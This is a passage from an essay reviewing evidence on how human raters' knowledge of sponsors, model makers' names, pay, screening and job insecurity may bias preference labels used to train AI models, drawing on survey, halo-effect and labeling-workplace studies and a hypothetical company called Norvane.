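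The researchers then offered some participants a bonus of 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the measured effect by 14 points in an experiment about attacking democracies and by 5 points in one about welfare, though the welfare result was borderline. Even the bonus didn't shift the answers of participants from the survey company Qualtrics.

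de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, got larger effects by being blunter. About 19,000 people did one of eleven standard tasks from behavioral economics, such as dividing money with a stranger or pressing keys for points. In the mild version, the instructions told one group that the researchers expected them to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told another group to expect less. In the strong version the instructions began "You will do us a favor if you", followed by the same request.

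With the mild instructions, the two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for most tasks. With the strong instructions, they differed by an average of 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. When de Quidt and colleagues had people do a task twice, the second time with a strong request, about 65 percent moved in the requested direction, 30 percent didn't move and 5 percent moved in the opposite direction. Workers on Mechanical Turk and members of a representative panel responded about equally.

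Such gaps can be roughly converted into label splits by assuming that raters would otherwise choose two responses equally often, that their leanings follow a bell curve, and that the two groups move equally far in opposite directions. A gap of 0.13 would then change the split from 50–50 to about 53–47 in favor of the requested response, and a gap of 0.6 would change it to about 62–38. The earlier Norvane example assumed that goodwill gives the company's responses 60 percent of the choices, which is a large effect by this standard, close to what an outright request for a favor might achieve.

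Differences in design help reconcile the two projects. Mummolo and Peterson told people about a difference between two versions of an experiment, but in most of the experiments each person saw only one version. To help the researchers, people had to work out which version they were in and which way to shift their answers, whereas de Quidt and colleagues told people exactly what to do. De Quidt and colleagues also measured shifts that affect both versions equally, and such shifts do not change D.

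Later work mostly points to small effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that learning the hypothesis changed what Prolific participants believed about the study but not how they answered. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the field in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally addresses it.

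*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* reports an attempt to fake results by pushing the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions. Even strong pushes didn't erase or reverse a real difference, but in the larger online samples they could create a difference where none existed. Raters are in much the same position when they compare two equally good versions of a model, and developers often compare models that differ only slightly.

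None of these participants knew the researchers or had any reason to like or resent them, so the experiments measure a general willingness to oblige. They don't show how much more a person would do for a company they admire, or whether someone who blames ChatGPT for losing a job would be among the 5 percent who do the opposite.

### From survey screens to labeling screens

So far the evidence comes from surveys and economic games. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, argues that labeling closely resembles a web survey because both present a person with a standard item and a fixed set of answers. If that's right, small features of a questionnaire that change survey answers should also change labels.

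Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 people to mark tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned people to five versions of the task, all using the same 3,000 tweets. One version showed both questions on a single screen. Two showed the questions on consecutive screens, one in each order. In the last two, people answered one question for all of their tweets (up to 50) and then went through them again for the other question.

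With both labels on one screen, people marked 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech and 51.6 percent as offensive. The share marked as hate speech was 33.5 percent when people went through all the tweets for hate speech first, and the share marked as offensive was 59.0 percent when they began with offensive language. An earlier experiment by Beck and others, which Kern, Eckman and colleagues cite, found that with two screens, people labeled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech if that question came first and 39.3 percent if it came second.

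The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model suited to classifying text, on the labels from each version. The copies differed in accuracy and in their predictions for new tweets. For offensive language, accuracy (averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets) ranged from 77.2 percent for the single-screen labels to 80.2 percent for one of the two-screen versions. The difference isn't large, but the change in layout affected the models as well as the labels.

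However, the models didn't do better on test labels from their own version of the task than on labels from the other versions. We would expect them to if each layout had taught its model a distinctive way of judging tweets. Some of the differences between the models may reflect how noisy the labels were, and some depended on which labels the researchers used for testing.

Beck also found that people became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. In another of his experiments, participants checked labels that had supposedly come from an AI, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct a label if they had to type in the right value. People who described themselves as more skeptical of AI checked the labels more accurately.

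This is one of the few studies to compare labelers' attitudes to AI with their work, and its result goes against the assumption that hostile raters produce worse labels. But it measured attitudes to AI in general rather than to a company, didn't assign those attitudes at random, and used a task with right answers, which a choice between two decent responses often lacks. None of these labeling experiments varied the sponsor's name. They show that other survey effects reach labels and models, so sponsor effects plausibly would too, but they don't measure how large those effects would be.

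### One survey or months of paid work

A survey respondent sees a sponsor's name once and answers for a few minutes, while raters may work on a project for weeks. This longer involvement could make the effect of knowing the sponsor either stronger or weaker.

Repeated work gives raters more time to find out who the client is, and any leaning they have affects hundreds of labels instead of one questionnaire. Repetition might also weaken the effect. Panel members seem to stop reading sponsors' names after enough invitations, and a rater on the four-hundredth comparison of the week may not be thinking about the developer. Beck's finding that labels drift during a task of an hour or less suggests that how raters label on the first day poorly predicts how they label later.

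Detailed guidelines should weaken the sponsor's influence by leaving raters less to interpret. Survey researchers rarely define "harassment" for their respondents, but raters often get pages of instructions on what counts as a good response. Those instructions don't settle every hard case, and knowing the sponsor may still influence how raters judge the rest.

Pay and scoring probably make the biggest difference. On Mechanical Turk, a 25-cent bonus produced demand effects when simply stating the hypothesis did not, and raters have far more at stake. But the bonus worked because participants knew which answers would earn it. Contracting firms that score raters usually compare their labels with a reference answer or with other raters' labels, so the safest label is the one the checker would choose. Raters' private feelings about the developer therefore have less influence when the expected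 answer is clear. When it is unclear, a rater worried about losing the project may wonder what the client would want, and any guess about who the client is becomes useful.

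## How a maker's name changes ratings of the same text

The sponsor experiments varied who was asking the questions. Raters may also know, or think they know, who wrote the responses, and this belief can affect their choices even if they don't know who the client is. To measure the effect, researchers show people the same text under different names, so any difference in the ratings must come from the name.

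### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike used the term "halo effect" for the way a general impression of a person influences judgments of particular qualities. The handbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for 137 aviation cadets rated by a single judge. The ratings for intelligence correlated 0.64 with those for character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique, where 0 means that two ratings are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall in step. The real link between intelligence and physique is unlikely to be that strong.

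Correlations can't prove a halo, though, because good qualities may really go together. So Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, ran an experiment in which the qualities stayed the same. They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a fairly strong French accent. Half saw him act warmly and say he enjoyed class discussion, while the other half saw him act coldly and explain he gave weekly quizzes because "you can't trust them to do the reading".

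On an eight-point scale, students' liking for the lecturer averaged 5.48 in the group that saw the warm version and 3.18 in the group that saw the cold one. Most of the warm group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. The warm group was evenly split on his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

Nisbett and Wilson showed both videos without sound to 34 other students, to check that the man in them hadn't simply smiled more when he was being warm. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. The silent videos couldn't show whether his accent was lighter when he was friendly, so the result for his accent is a little less secure.

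The students didn't notice the influence. Most of those the researchers asked said their liking for the lecturer hadn't affected their other ratings. Students in the cold group thought his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had lowered their ratings of those traits. Most stuck to their denials when pressed. One said, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". If raters are like these students, a developer would learn little by asking them whether their opinion of a company affects their labels.

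Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak version, people use their general impression to fill in what they don't know. A rater who admires Norvane might trust a date in its model's answer without checking it. In the strong version, the impression changes how people judge something they can see for themselves, so the same rater might find Norvane's paragraph more graceful. Raters can read both responses in full, but if they lack the training to check the contents, as many data workers say they do, the weak version can still easily influence their ratings.

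A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer to a rater's work because participants judged a text. Male students rated an essay much higher if they believed an attractive woman, rather than an unattractive one, had written it. The difference was largest when the essay was poor.

Ratings of different qualities of AI text also tend to be correlated. In Karim (2026), *Artificial Aesthetics*, 117 people rated unnamed responses from four models for clarity, tone, prose quality, conciseness and originality. A single factor explained 63 percent of the variation. Karim interprets this as a halo effect, but as with the cadets, a response that is good in one way may actually be good in the others. Still, a developer that asks for separate scores on accuracy, tone and helpfulness can't assume that a rater's feelings about a company would affect only one of them.

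### "Human" and "AI" labels

Most experiments that vary the source of a text compare human with AI authors. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, used three kinds of text: introductions to Wikipedia articles and AI rewrites of them, human and AI summaries of news articles, and human and AI arguments on controversial topics. The AI versions came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose the better text in each pair and made 16,200 judgments in total. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and others saw the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" swapped.

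Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used the same three conditions with literary texts. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They picked 30 of these and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people each judged five styles, choosing which of the two texts matched the named style better. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the text actually written by a human.

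| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8 | 64.8 | 31.6 |
| Summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0 | 60.8 | 23.5 |
| Arguments (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9 | 63.7 | 31.6 |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7 | 52.2 | 38.5 |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI text in all four tasks. With correct labels they preferred the human text, and with swapped labels they preferred the AI text by a wide margin. Swapping the labels changed the result by 13.7 percentage points in the literary experiment, so the label must have determined at least one choice in seven. In the other three tasks the change was 32 to 37 points, or about one choice in three.

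Averaging the correct and swapped conditions largely removes the difference in quality between the texts and leaves the effect of the label. On that average, the text with the human label won about 57 percent of the literary comparisons and 66 to 69 percent of the others. The Norvane example assumed that goodwill gives a company's responses 60 percent of the choices, which is within the range of these results.

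A third experiment, reported in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (Parshakov and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. The researchers took 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as what started the Second World War. They gave 846 people a choice between a human answer and an answer from one of four AI models, and told a random half of them which was which. People mostly preferred the AI answers either way. Knowing the source raised the log-odds of choosing the human answer by 0.109, enough to move the share choosing it from, say, 40 percent to about 43 percent.

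Even this small effect is uncertain. Parshakov and colleagues calculated their margins of error by grouping people by gender, which leaves too few groups for a reliable estimate. The AI answers were also longer on average than the human ones (1,854 to 2,265 characters, depending on the model, against 1,515). The difference in length may have made the choice easier and reduced the label's influence.

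Working conditions may also explain some of the gap between the experiments. Zhu and colleagues accepted workers with a fairly low approval rate (anything above 80 percent) and paid 42 to 60 cents per task. The median worker spent about four minutes reading a whole news article and two summaries, so workers might have used the label as a shortcut. Contract raters with tight time limits may do the same, but nobody seems to have tested whether time pressure strengthens a label's effect.

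The literary experiment labeled the text as either Queneau's, in Barbara Wright's translation, or GPT-4's, so some participants may have been deferring to a famous author rather than rejecting AI. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with more neutral labels, but only with AI models as the judges.

Their results also suggest that labels matter less when people can check the answer. One style was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, here "e". Queneau's version, in translation, followed the rule, while GPT-4's broke it nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, but only 6 of 33 did when the labels were swapped and it carried the human label. With so few people, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the human label helped GPT-4's version.

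An authorship label can also change what people think of a text without changing how much the text persuades them. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy. The arguments moved their views by almost 10 points, and labeling the author as an AI or a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the label. Preference data, however, record which text people call better, and the larger effects appeared in those judgments.

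### Company and country names

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same responses under the names of different real AI companies. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar test on AI judges, whose scores shifted when responses carried false model names.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, ran the closest human experiment, which varied the stated country of a chatbot's maker. They had 403 American adults debate the chatbot about government surveillance or social media. They told some participants it was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed.

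Before the debate, people told that the chatbot was Chinese trusted it less to be honest and to care about its users than people told it was American. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the American-label group would report more of this trust than one from the Chinese-label group about 57 times in 100. Both groups had equal trust in its competence. After three rounds of debate, people had moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference to how far they moved or how objective they found the chatbot. The researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't recall the model's name and country, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

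The experiment could rule out differences in persuasion larger than 0.28 standard deviations. By the rough conversion used earlier for demand effects, a difference that large would turn an even split into about 56 to 44, so a smaller effect that still matters could have gone undetected. The participants also never compared two responses, and they had no history with either company because both were invented.

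Other evidence on names is thinner. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports that people trusted health advice from a specialized "AI nurse" no more than advice from ChatGPT. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a graduate student in China says she uses DeepSeek to keep her data away from the US government, but trusts ChatGPT more for complaints about her university because the Chinese government won't see them. Her trust depends on what she is using the chatbot for and has little to do with which one writes better answers. A survey question about "trust in the company" could easily miss that difference.

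The effects of "human" and "AI" labels probably overstate how much a company's name would change ratings in an ordinary comparison. If both responses come from AI models, a dislike of AI lowers both ratings and mostly cancels out. People who dislike AI also push the result in the same direction, while raters may disagree about a particular company, as respondents did about the gun owners' coalition. But a company's name could have a larger effect on some people. Katya blamed ChatGPT for losing her job, so OpenAI's name might matter more to her than the word "AI" does to most people.

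### Why a name can tip a choice

The formula that reward models use for raters' choices also helps to explain when a name should matter. Suppose that d is how much better response A seems to a rater who doesn't know its maker, and that the maker's name adds a fixed amount b:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d + b)

If b is 0.4 and the responses are equally good, the name raises A's chance from 50 to 60 percent. If A is better by 1, the chance rises from 73 to 80 percent, and if A is better by 3, from 95 to 97 percent. A name that strongly influences close calls would therefore hardly affect easy ones. A real name may not add the same amount every time, but the lipogram result is at least consistent with this model.

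When options don't differ in quality, a trivial factor can affect which one people choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment, reported by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people explained their choice by differences that didn't exist.

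Wu then tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they express. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked why they had chosen it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

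Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9 percent). Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness. In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant had picked an answer that mentioned the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

People may have been less confused than the 9 percent figure suggests. In another 34.5 percent of the swapped trials, the reasons people gave still matched the response they had originally chosen, so they remembered something about it. The reasons matched the swapped response in 21 percent of trials, and in the remaining 35.5 percent they were too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap afterwards. Some of them may have noticed it at the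 time and thought it wasn't worth mentioning.

The experiment is some evidence that many preferences between AI responses are weak. People often defended a response they had rejected moments before, and their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Seeing the name of a company they admired might have changed some of those choices.

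Wu's experiment doesn't show that a maker's name would have changed people's choices. Wu swapped the responses after people had chosen, so the swap couldn't have influenced the choice. The original label could still have been sensible, since people can forget a good decision. Wu also didn't measure how strongly the human participants preferred one response to the other. The finding that weak preferences are easier to swap comes from a separate experiment with AI judges. The page with the swapped response showed only that response, while professional labeling software often keeps both in view, which would make a swap easier to spot.

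### Clues that remain when names are hidden

A developer can remove company names from the labeling screen, but the responses still contain developer cues. The most obvious is a model naming itself or its maker, which can happen even when the question isn't about the model's identity. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 percent of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, and other companies' models named it in 15 percent. If a rater initially thinks an answer is equally likely to come from an Anthropic model or another company's model, seeing it recommend Claude should make the rater about 86 percent sure that it came from Anthropic (92 / (92 + 15)). Few prompts ask for such a recommendation, though, so most answers won't contain this clue.

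Refusals can also reveal which model wrote a response. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, Baidu's chatbot Ernie at one time told some users to "talk about something else". A rater who has seen a stock phrase like this a few times will probably recognize it. If that rater marks the response down, it's hard to know whether dislike of the company played any part, because an unhelpful refusal deserves a low rating whichever model wrote it.

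On political questions, an answer's framing may suggest which country its maker is from. An article from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy compares how two chatbots described a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. ChatGPT presented it as a threat to global stability, and DeepSeek presented it as a challenge to American dominance. A rater could guess the origin of either answer without seeing a name, and may also agree with one of them, so it is hard to separate the rater's political views from their attitude toward the maker.

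Style is a less obvious clue but appears in nearly every response. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Zatuchin (2026) found that the text of a single brand recommendation can be enough to identify which model wrote it. People may not be able to do this. When Zhu and colleagues hid the labels and asked people which of two texts a human had written, they were wrong about half the time for rewritten passages and arguments, and 43 percent of the time for summaries.

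Karim's participants gave the four models consistently different ratings without knowing their names, but people can tell two writers apart without knowing who they are. "Model A" was also the same model in all three of a participant's tasks, so people could form an opinion of it as they went along. Karim reports a "brand premium" for ChatGPT because people who chose its responses bid more for access the better they thought the style was. They never saw the brand, so the premium must have come from something in the responses.

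Raters have more practice than these participants. Someone who reads hundreds of responses a week, or who uses one company's chatbot at home as Ines does, might well learn to recognize a model's habits. There seem to be no published figures on how often raters identify the model correctly.

Raters' guesses about who made a response can bias their ratings even when the guesses are wrong. In the earlier Norvane example, raters could tell who made each response, and bulleted responses won about 59 percent of their pairs with unbulleted ones. If the developer hides the names and equally loyal raters assume, with full confidence, that any response with bullet points is Norvane's, the bulleted response wins 60 percent of those pairs, including the ones in which the rival wrote it. Less confident raters would favor it less, but hiding the names would not by itself stop the reward model from learning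 to prefer bullet points.

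## How pay, screening and job security affect labels

Raters depend on a contracting firm for their next task, and they know that someone may check their work. These pressures can change a label even if the developer hides every company name and the rater has no idea who built the model.

Raters may give the labels they think the client wants, because they could lose work by disagreeing. The developer may also have hired only people who already agreed with it. Raters who feel badly treated may stop trying, and those who feel well treated may take more care or judge more kindly.

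### Guessing what the client wants

The best evidence that labelers guess what clients want comes from studies of labeling workplaces. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on 24 interviews and several weeks of fieldwork at labeling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. A potential client asked the Buenos Aires company to count and classify vehicles in gas station video but gave it no list of categories, so the team had to decide whether an SUV was a car. Nati, a quality analyst, explained how they decided: "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

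Her colleague Elisabeth recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong. When the researchers asked what quality meant, people at both companies gave similar answers about doing what the client expects.

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, analyzed 210 instruction documents and did 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at a company in Argentina. Some clients put threats in their instructions, such as "low quality responses will be banned and not paid". Gonzalo, who labeled hateful posts, gave the example "kick the latinos out". He said clients would not regard it as hateful, but a Latino would read it differently. He also said clients mark work as wrong when it differs from their own view, so he knew which label was safe as well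 as what he himself thought.

Some of these workers had a lot to lose if they made mistakes. Olivia, who has diabetes and pays for her own insulin, had no other income. Workers also wrote guides for each other in Spanish on how to apply a client's categories and avoid a ban. A guide like this could spread one person's wrong guess about the client to many others, who would then make the same mistakes even if they had never met.

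Managers and past experience, as well as fear of losing work, can lead workers to guess what a client wants. The Argentine company paid its workers a regular salary and left threats out of its written instructions, yet its managers encouraged them to think about "what the client might want". *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) describes a client who rejected finished work because the labels didn't separate dry grass from gravel, which the original guidelines didn't require. After a rejection like that, it would be sensible for workers to look for unwritten rules.

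Most of these people labeled images or short texts. In the job closest to preference labeling, workers compared a search engine's results with a competitor's, on a platform owned by the search engine's maker. Miceli and Posada don't report whether the workers favored their client.

If raters guessed what a reviewer would prefer, weak opinions would look strong in preference data. Suppose Norvane's raters think there is a 60 percent chance that a reviewer would prefer the more cautious of two medical answers. Their safest policy is to pick the cautious answer every time, rather than six times in ten. If they pick it 95 percent of the time, its Bradley–Terry score will be 2.9 points higher than the other answer's, compared with only 0.4 points higher for a 60–40 split. The raters would also agree with each other almost perfectly, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign of good labels.

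Raters who don't know a task's purpose presumably have to guess it, and their guesses won't necessarily lead them to favor the developer's model. Those who think the developer is looking for weaknesses might judge its model more harshly. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites research in which people judged the same data differently depending on what they heard about how the labels would be used. It also cites a finding that more than two-thirds of annotators thought knowing a task's purpose would help them.

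No published experiment appears to have assigned raters to secure or insecure jobs and compared their preference labels. The interviews show that people guess, but not how many labels their guessing changes.

### Hiring people who already agree

Raters hired because they share the developer's standards don't need to guess them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank responses to the same prompt, then compared the results with their own flags and rankings. Coyne notes that they used 75 percent agreement as a soft cutoff. In choosing raters, they also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to judge.

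Tests like this are common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening. For its Llama 2 model, Meta tested whether workers were aligned with its quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics. According to *Decoding Alignment*, it is unclear whether Meta tested the people who compared responses in this way.

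In early work, Anthropic's researchers chose raters who wrote well, expecting them to have better judgment. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that these raters agreed 63 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for InstructGPT's. The two projects gave raters different tasks, so screening may not explain the gap.

A screening cutoff can turn a modest difference between candidates into a large imbalance among the raters hired. Suppose half of all candidates share Norvane's preference for cautious answers and agree with its researchers on 80 percent of comparisons, while the other half agree on 70 percent. Norvane gives every candidate 40 comparisons and hires those who match its researchers on at least 30. About 84 percent of the candidates who share its preference will pass, compared with 31 percent of the others, so about 73 percent of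 the people it hires will share its preference.

Screening would probably have a much smaller effect on raters' feelings about the company. If 60 percent of the candidates who share Norvane's taste like the company, and 40 percent of the others do, screening raises the share of raters who like it only from 50 to 55 percent. These numbers are invented, and no study seems to have measured whether people who share a developer's standards also think better of it.

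Some evidence suggests that screening made little difference to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of raters through the same contracting firms without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with each other 77 percent of the time, slightly more than the screened raters did, and they also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. If the test had selected people with unusual tastes, the two sets of raters should have differed more.

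However, many of those comparisons were easy. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85 percent of the time, and people with quite different tastes can agree on such choices. A test of raters' attitudes to sensitive text would matter most for prompts with sensitive content, but these made up only about 7 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on four-fifths of their raters and used them to predict the choices of the remaining fifth. The predictions were right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the raters whose labels the models had learned from. But both groups were drawn from the raters who produced the training data, all of whom had been through the screening. The test therefore shows that these raters resembled one another, but not how they differed from the candidates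 Ouyang and colleagues turned away.

Selection also continues after hiring. Rodolfo, who worked on one of the Venezuelan platforms, told Miceli and Posada that the platform expelled people whose work didn't match what the client thought was right, even if they had followed the instructions.

Raters screened for sharing the developer's taste can produce the same labels as raters who guess what the developer wants. If both groups were promised that they wouldn't lose work for disagreeing, the guessers might start to choose differently, but the screened raters would have no reason to.

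If a developer then asks the same raters to evaluate the finished model, their approval is weak evidence that other people would approve of it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, calls this kind of evaluation "perilous". Training rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process, and the same raters are likely to repeat those quirks when they judge the result.

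### Resentment and effort

The pay cuts and sudden cancellations that raters describe could lead some of them to do the minimum. It would be hard to tell from their careless labels whether they were angry with the developer or the contracting firm.

The damage from careless rating depends on the shortcut raters take. Suppose a fifth of all labels come from raters who click on the left-hand response without reading. If the developer randomizes the order, these labels add noise, and a response that careful raters prefer 80 percent of the time wins 74 percent of the time. If those raters instead choose the longer response, the longer of two equally good responses wins 60 percent of the time, and the reward model learns to favor length.

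Checking whether raters agree might not expose the shortcut, because two people who always choose the longer response agree every time. Similarly, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) notes that when people review labels suggested by an AI, their agreement can overstate quality if the same suggestion has influenced all of them.

Raters have reasons to hurry. Interviewees in *Whose AI Dream?* described stressful targets and called tasks "good" if they took less time. But people who hurry to meet a target aren't necessarily resentful, and there is little evidence that resentment itself makes labels worse.

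The evidence on pay is mixed. In the studies that Beck and colleagues review, performance bonuses made workers more engaged in some cases and had no effect in others, and higher fixed pay didn't consistently improve labels. Low pay also differs from unfair treatment. Someone who accepts a low rate from the start may not feel cheated, but someone whose rate drops for the same work, as Lindsay's did, probably will.

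No published field experiment appears to have measured how cutting raters' pay, or treating them unfairly in another way, affects their preference labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged stress might also change what raters reward, but they have not yet tested this hypothesis.

Job insecurity should limit how much resentful raters lower the quality of their labels. Raters who need the work have to avoid obvious mistakes, so they can most easily save effort on close comparisons, where a reviewer can't call either choice wrong.

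### An experiment on attitudes to AI

In Beck's experiment with 2,784 people, those skeptical of AI checked its labels more accurately. This is the most direct evidence so far that a labeler's attitudes can predict the quality of their work.

Beck and colleagues asked 3,187 people in the United States six questions about their attitudes toward AI and automation. A week later they invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated job. Only 1,230 of them took part, so the researchers recruited others who hadn't answered the survey. More than half of the people who did the job therefore have no attitude score.

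Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors.

The experiment randomly varied three things. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and half of all participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. The researchers measured accuracy on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

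The skeptics did better mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues concluded that these attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did, although some differences by age, sex and ethnicity were also significant.

The bonus had no consistent effect. It was worth more than a third of the £1.95 fee, but only one person in ten would receive it, and many may already have been doing their best. A bonus also can't teach people accounting rules they don't know, and they caught only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding those rules, compared with 82 percent of misspelled numbers.

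People who had to type in the correct value rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones. After adjustment for other factors, their accuracy was about the same as other people's. Raters might likewise avoid marking a response as harmful if they then have to explain why.

The skeptics' advantage may depend on how many of the figures were wrong. Suppose, using made-up rates, that skeptics catch 70 percent of wrong figures and reject 25 percent of correct ones, while enthusiasts catch 60 percent and reject 20 percent. With four wrong figures out of seven, skeptics get 72 percent right and enthusiasts 69 percent. If only one figure in ten is wrong, enthusiasts do better, with 78 percent right to the skeptics' 74.5 percent.

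The survey measured attitudes toward AI in general, not toward any company. A person can enjoy using AI and still dislike Norvane, so the experiment can't show whether people who resent a developer would judge its model fairly.

### Gratitude, care and leniency

Raters who feel well treated may want to reciprocate. They could work carefully, which should make their labels more consistent and help them catch more factual errors. They could also rate leniently and let errors pass.

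Like goodwill, leniency would mostly cancel out when raters compare two responses from the same developer. It would affect scores for single responses more. InstructGPT's raters also gave each response a quality score from 1 to 7 and marked problems such as harmful advice. A lenient rater could raise every score and mark fewer problems without changing any rankings.

Workers at the Argentine company earned the legal minimum, about $1.70 an hour in 2019, but all those interviewed were satisfied because their earlier jobs had been worse. Nati, a quality analyst, told Miceli and Posada, "Now I have a desk, a future, and I feel appreciated." She was apparently the same person who had described trying to guess what the client would value. Gratitude may have been part of her motive, but ambition or worry about losing a client could also have led her to guess in the same way.

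InstructGPT's raters seem to have been fairly content too. They could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and in an anonymous survey that only 19 of about 40 answered, they generally said they enjoyed the work and found the pay fair. The researchers didn't compare the survey answers with the labels. As with resentment, there appears to be no published field experiment in which researchers treated some raters better than others and then checked whether their preference labels were more careful or more lenient.

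### When pleasing the client is the job

Much of this is arguably not a problem. The developer pays raters to apply its standards, so a rater who works out what the client wants and supplies it is doing the job well. A machine learning engineer told Miceli and Posada, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers.

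Whether the objection works depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have: extending the developer's judgment, providing evidence, or exercising authority on the public's behalf.

The objection is strongest when the raters' job is to apply the developer's judgment. If Norvane wants its chatbot to sound formal, a rater who prefers a chatty tone should set that preference aside, and Norvane can reasonably hire people who find this easy. Coyne argues that developers have a legitimate say over style because the product is theirs.

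A rater who conforms to the wrong thing still makes an error. Elisabeth tried to apply her client's standards but misread them. A rater might also choose Norvane's response over a rival's to flatter the company, when its researchers wanted to know which was better and would have chosen the rival's themselves.

When raters are asked about facts, they make an error if they conform instead of reporting what they know. Suppose three pharmacists judge which of two responses gives the right dose of a drug, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 78 percent of the time. If all three instead copy the same guess about what the client believes, and that guess is right 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, the same as one pharmacist.

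Raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether it finds a joke offensive. Some disagreement is then part of what the developer is trying to measure. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes, which it treats as noise, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences, which researchers should keep. If Gonzalo labels a sentence as harmless because the client would, the data will not include the opinion of someone the sentence was aimed at.

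Conformity does the most harm when raters are supposed to have authority. Coyne gives the example of whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He thinks developers should seek binding public input on such questions from a representative group of raters who act like a small legislature. A developer that removes members for disagreeing with it defeats the purpose, as does a contracting firm that can end a member's income over a vote. Most contract raters couldn't fill this role anyway, since nobody chose them to represent the public.

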